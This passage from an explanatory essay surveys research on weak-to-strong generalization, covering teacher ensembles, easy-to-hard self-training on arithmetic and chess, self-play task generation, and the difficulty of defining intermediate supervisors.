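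Liu and Alahi also measured what specialists could achieve if an oracle chose the right one for every picture, and found that each doubling of the number of teachers raised the teachers' accuracy by more than 5 points. Some of this gain comes from the oracle's choice itself, because choosing the right one of eight specialists narrows the possible classes from 1,000 to 125. Their practical method, in which the student chooses the specialist, captured about two-thirds of the improvement. The extra accuracy therefore depends heavily on the student's pretrained features, which are good enough to tell roughly what a picture shows. All of these tests were on images, and Liu and Alahi say they don't know whether the results extend to language.

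*EnsemW2S* (2025) combines weak language models by boosting: each new model concentrates on the examples the earlier ones got wrong, and the models then vote. This made the weak teachers considerably more accurate, and often the students too. When GPT-2-medium models taught GPT-2-large, the PGR even exceeded 100%, so the student did better than the same model trained on true labels. The results were worse when the weak models had trained on easy questions and the students faced hard ones. With the smallest GPT-2 as teacher and GPT-2-xl or larger as student, the ensembles became more accurate but the students did not, so a better teacher is evidently not enough if the gap in capability is still too large. *EnsemW2S* also concludes that capability distinguishes weak models from strong ones better than size does, which agrees with Mirzadeh's work on teacher assistants.

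### From easy tasks to slightly harder ones

Tasks are easier to arrange in steps than supervisors are. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on true solutions to chess puzzles up to a certain difficulty, then tested them on puzzles of all difficulties. Lichess, the source of the puzzles, rates each one by how often people solve it. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on average across the test set. With a training cutoff of 900 or 1,200, they also did better than the untuned model on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1,500. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than the untuned model, or slightly worse.

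A stepwise method needs a model that improves a little way past its training range. One could use it to label the puzzles just beyond that range, train on those, and repeat the process with harder puzzles. Burns and colleagues did not try this, but Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues did so with arithmetic in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025).

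They started with a small transformer of 14 million parameters, which learned to add numbers from 2 million solved problems with 1 to 16 digits. The digits were in reverse order, with the units first, which makes addition easier for such models. Then they repeated three operations:

1. Generate 50,000 new problems that are one digit longer than the last batch.
2. Let the current model answer them.
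3. Train it for 1,500 steps on the original solved problems and all the self-labelled ones, with half of the training examples drawn from the newest batch.

After about 84 rounds, the model added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. A model that had learned to copy or reverse strings of up to 10 digits reached lengths of more than 120 digits in the same way.

This is gradual self-training in nearly its original form. The set-up is about as favourable as it can be, because length measures difficulty exactly and anyone can generate as many 17-digit problems as they like without averaging or transporting anything. The original problems also stay in the training set, so the model keeps training on correct answers for short numbers, which it does not do under the plain algorithm from the first section.

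Some tasks required filtering the self-made labels. Without it, models failed at multiplication and at finding the shortest path through a maze, because errors in the labels accumulated until the models collapsed, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Two simple filters prevented this, one that discards answers based on their length and one that keeps only answers that win a majority vote. The speed of the schedule also mattered, and increasing the difficulty carelessly could make training fail. Models pretrained on text progressed faster and further.

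The earlier ambiguity about paths remains, though it is less serious. Suppose a model adds correctly up to 16 digits but has learned never to carry past the 20th column. The original problems are too short to reveal this. When the problems grow beyond 20 digits, the model labels some of them wrongly and makes the error permanent by training on its own answers. A majority vote wouldn't help if the answers shared the error. The results on reverse addition suggest that the model had learned the right rule, or something very close to it, before the first round.

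Some examples may also be intermediate between easy and hard. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Shin and others about data points that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. A weak model can label such a point from the easy pattern, and a strong model that trains on the label can learn the hard pattern as well. Where such points are common, the weak model's labels alone let the strong model learn to handle hard examples. This is similar to repeated self-training on varied targets, where some of the target images were already close to the source.

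### Tasks that a model writes for itself

Outside arithmetic, somebody has to produce the harder tasks, and some recent systems use a model for this as well. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model writes coding problems and tries to solve them, and training rewards it for both. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses two copies of the same starting model. The proposer writes questions that require several searches to answer, and the solver answers them. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, so it moves towards harder ones. *R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang, Wenhao Yu and colleagues, likewise aims to improve a reasoning model without any starting data.

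In such a system, task difficulty adjusts automatically to the solver, so nobody has to decide how far apart to space the steps. Lee and colleagues made that choice themselves when they added one digit per round.

The source of the answers then matters. *Absolute Zero* uses code because a computer can run it and check the result. *Dr. Zero* relies on an external search environment. Both provide new information about what is true at each step, which an unlabelled intermediate domain doesn't. Such systems are closer to ordinary training on generated problems with reliable solutions, and their success is weak evidence about pseudo-labels.

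If the solver's own answers served as labels, the labels would get worse as the questions got harder. The proposer is rewarded most for questions at the edge of the solver's ability, where the solver's answers are least reliable. The key measure is therefore the share of correct labels in each round, checked against answers from outside the system. Final benchmark scores can't replace it, because a system can improve for several rounds while its labels get worse.

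### Where is the midpoint between two supervisors?

A bridge with one extra support, a photograph from 1950 and a digit rotated by 30 degrees all have a recognisable place between source and target, but no established measure places one supervisor between two others. The obvious candidates are model size, training compute and accuracy. Size is easy to look up, but it put the best teacher assistant in the wrong place. Accuracy worked better, but measuring it requires true labels, and two supervisors with the same accuracy can make entirely different mistakes.

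The share of examples on which two supervisors disagree looks more promising because it behaves like a distance and can be measured without true labels, but it does not single out a midpoint. Suppose a weak teacher and a perfect supervisor disagree on 40 of 100 two-class examples. A supervisor is exactly halfway between them if it agrees with the teacher on 20 of these, with the perfect supervisor on the other 20, and with both on the remaining 60. There are about 138 billion ways to choose the 20, and each gives a supervisor with 80% accuracy.

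These supervisors would not be equally good teachers. One might be wrong on 20 scattered examples, and a student will probably not learn these errors because they look like random noise. Another might be wrong on 20 examples that all contain a negation, and a student can easily learn that mistake. Burns and colleagues found in initial experiments that students did better when the teacher's errors were hard to imitate. So the structure of the errors matters as well as their number, and nobody has yet defined a distance that measures it.

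*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves for a regression setting, under certain assumptions, that the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. The assumptions have to be strong, because two students can depart from the same teacher in opposite directions, and usually at most one of them is moving towards the truth. Adding up the disagreements between neighbours in a chain would therefore measure its progress without true labels only where those assumptions hold. For classification, the paper finds that the student is limited mainly by the weak model and the training objective. It recommends starting with an accurate, well-calibrated teacher and not training the student for too long.

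Intermediate tasks are easier to construct than intermediate supervisors, at least where difficulty has a natural unit such as digits or steps through a maze. Burns and colleagues tried to create a similar scale for language tasks by defining an example's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently gets it right. This requires true labels and a series of models of different sizes. They also asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier. Its ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings and model performance on mathematics, but not on some of the language tasks, where it tended to rate long questions as hard even when small models answered them correctly.

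### What an intermediate model adds

An intermediate model trained only on weak labels gets no true labels beyond those used to train the weak teacher, just as generated intermediate points add no information beyond the source and target data. But unlike those points, the model also has its own pretraining, often on a very large amount of text or images, which can help it correct some of the teacher's mistakes.

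Burns and colleagues argue that weak labels don't have to teach a strong model new abilities, because they need only identify which of its existing abilities to use. This is the main reply to the objection that weak labels can't teach a strong model anything. For example, a model that can write complicated code has presumably already learned to represent whether the code does what the user asked. Several results fit this account. The ImageNet students recovered 42% to 58% of the gap despite never having seen a class label in pretraining. On many tasks, five worked examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest language models. The largest Qwen3 student was 27 points ahead of its teacher before seeing any of the teacher's labels.

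The same facts weaken the case for intermediate supervisors. If the strong model already has the ability and needs only a hint, the weak teacher can give the hint directly, and a middle-sized model mostly adds another set of mistakes. That may be why the chain helped so little on language tasks. A chain would be more useful where the strong model doesn't recognise the task from a few bad labels, as seems to have happened with the larger students in chess.

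Pretraining also can't correct every error in the weak teacher's labels. Suppose a strong model's features separate two kinds of medical scan perfectly, but nothing in its pretraining indicates which kind doctors call healthy. If the weak teacher swaps the two labels, every intermediate model and the student will learn the swap. As on the circle, the unlabelled data can't reveal the reversal, but a few true labels would.

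Burns and colleagues also warn that pretraining may have made their results too optimistic. The models' training text probably included questions much like those in the language tasks, with answers written by people. A future model might learn abilities by trial and error that no person has ever demonstrated, and weak labels might not bring those out as easily.

They see a second problem in the errors themselves. Small models make odd mistakes that are hard for large models to copy, which helps the student ignore them. Human mistakes are easier to copy, because a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has learned to predict what people would say, including when they are wrong. A chain that began with human supervisors would therefore start with the errors a strong model can imitate best.
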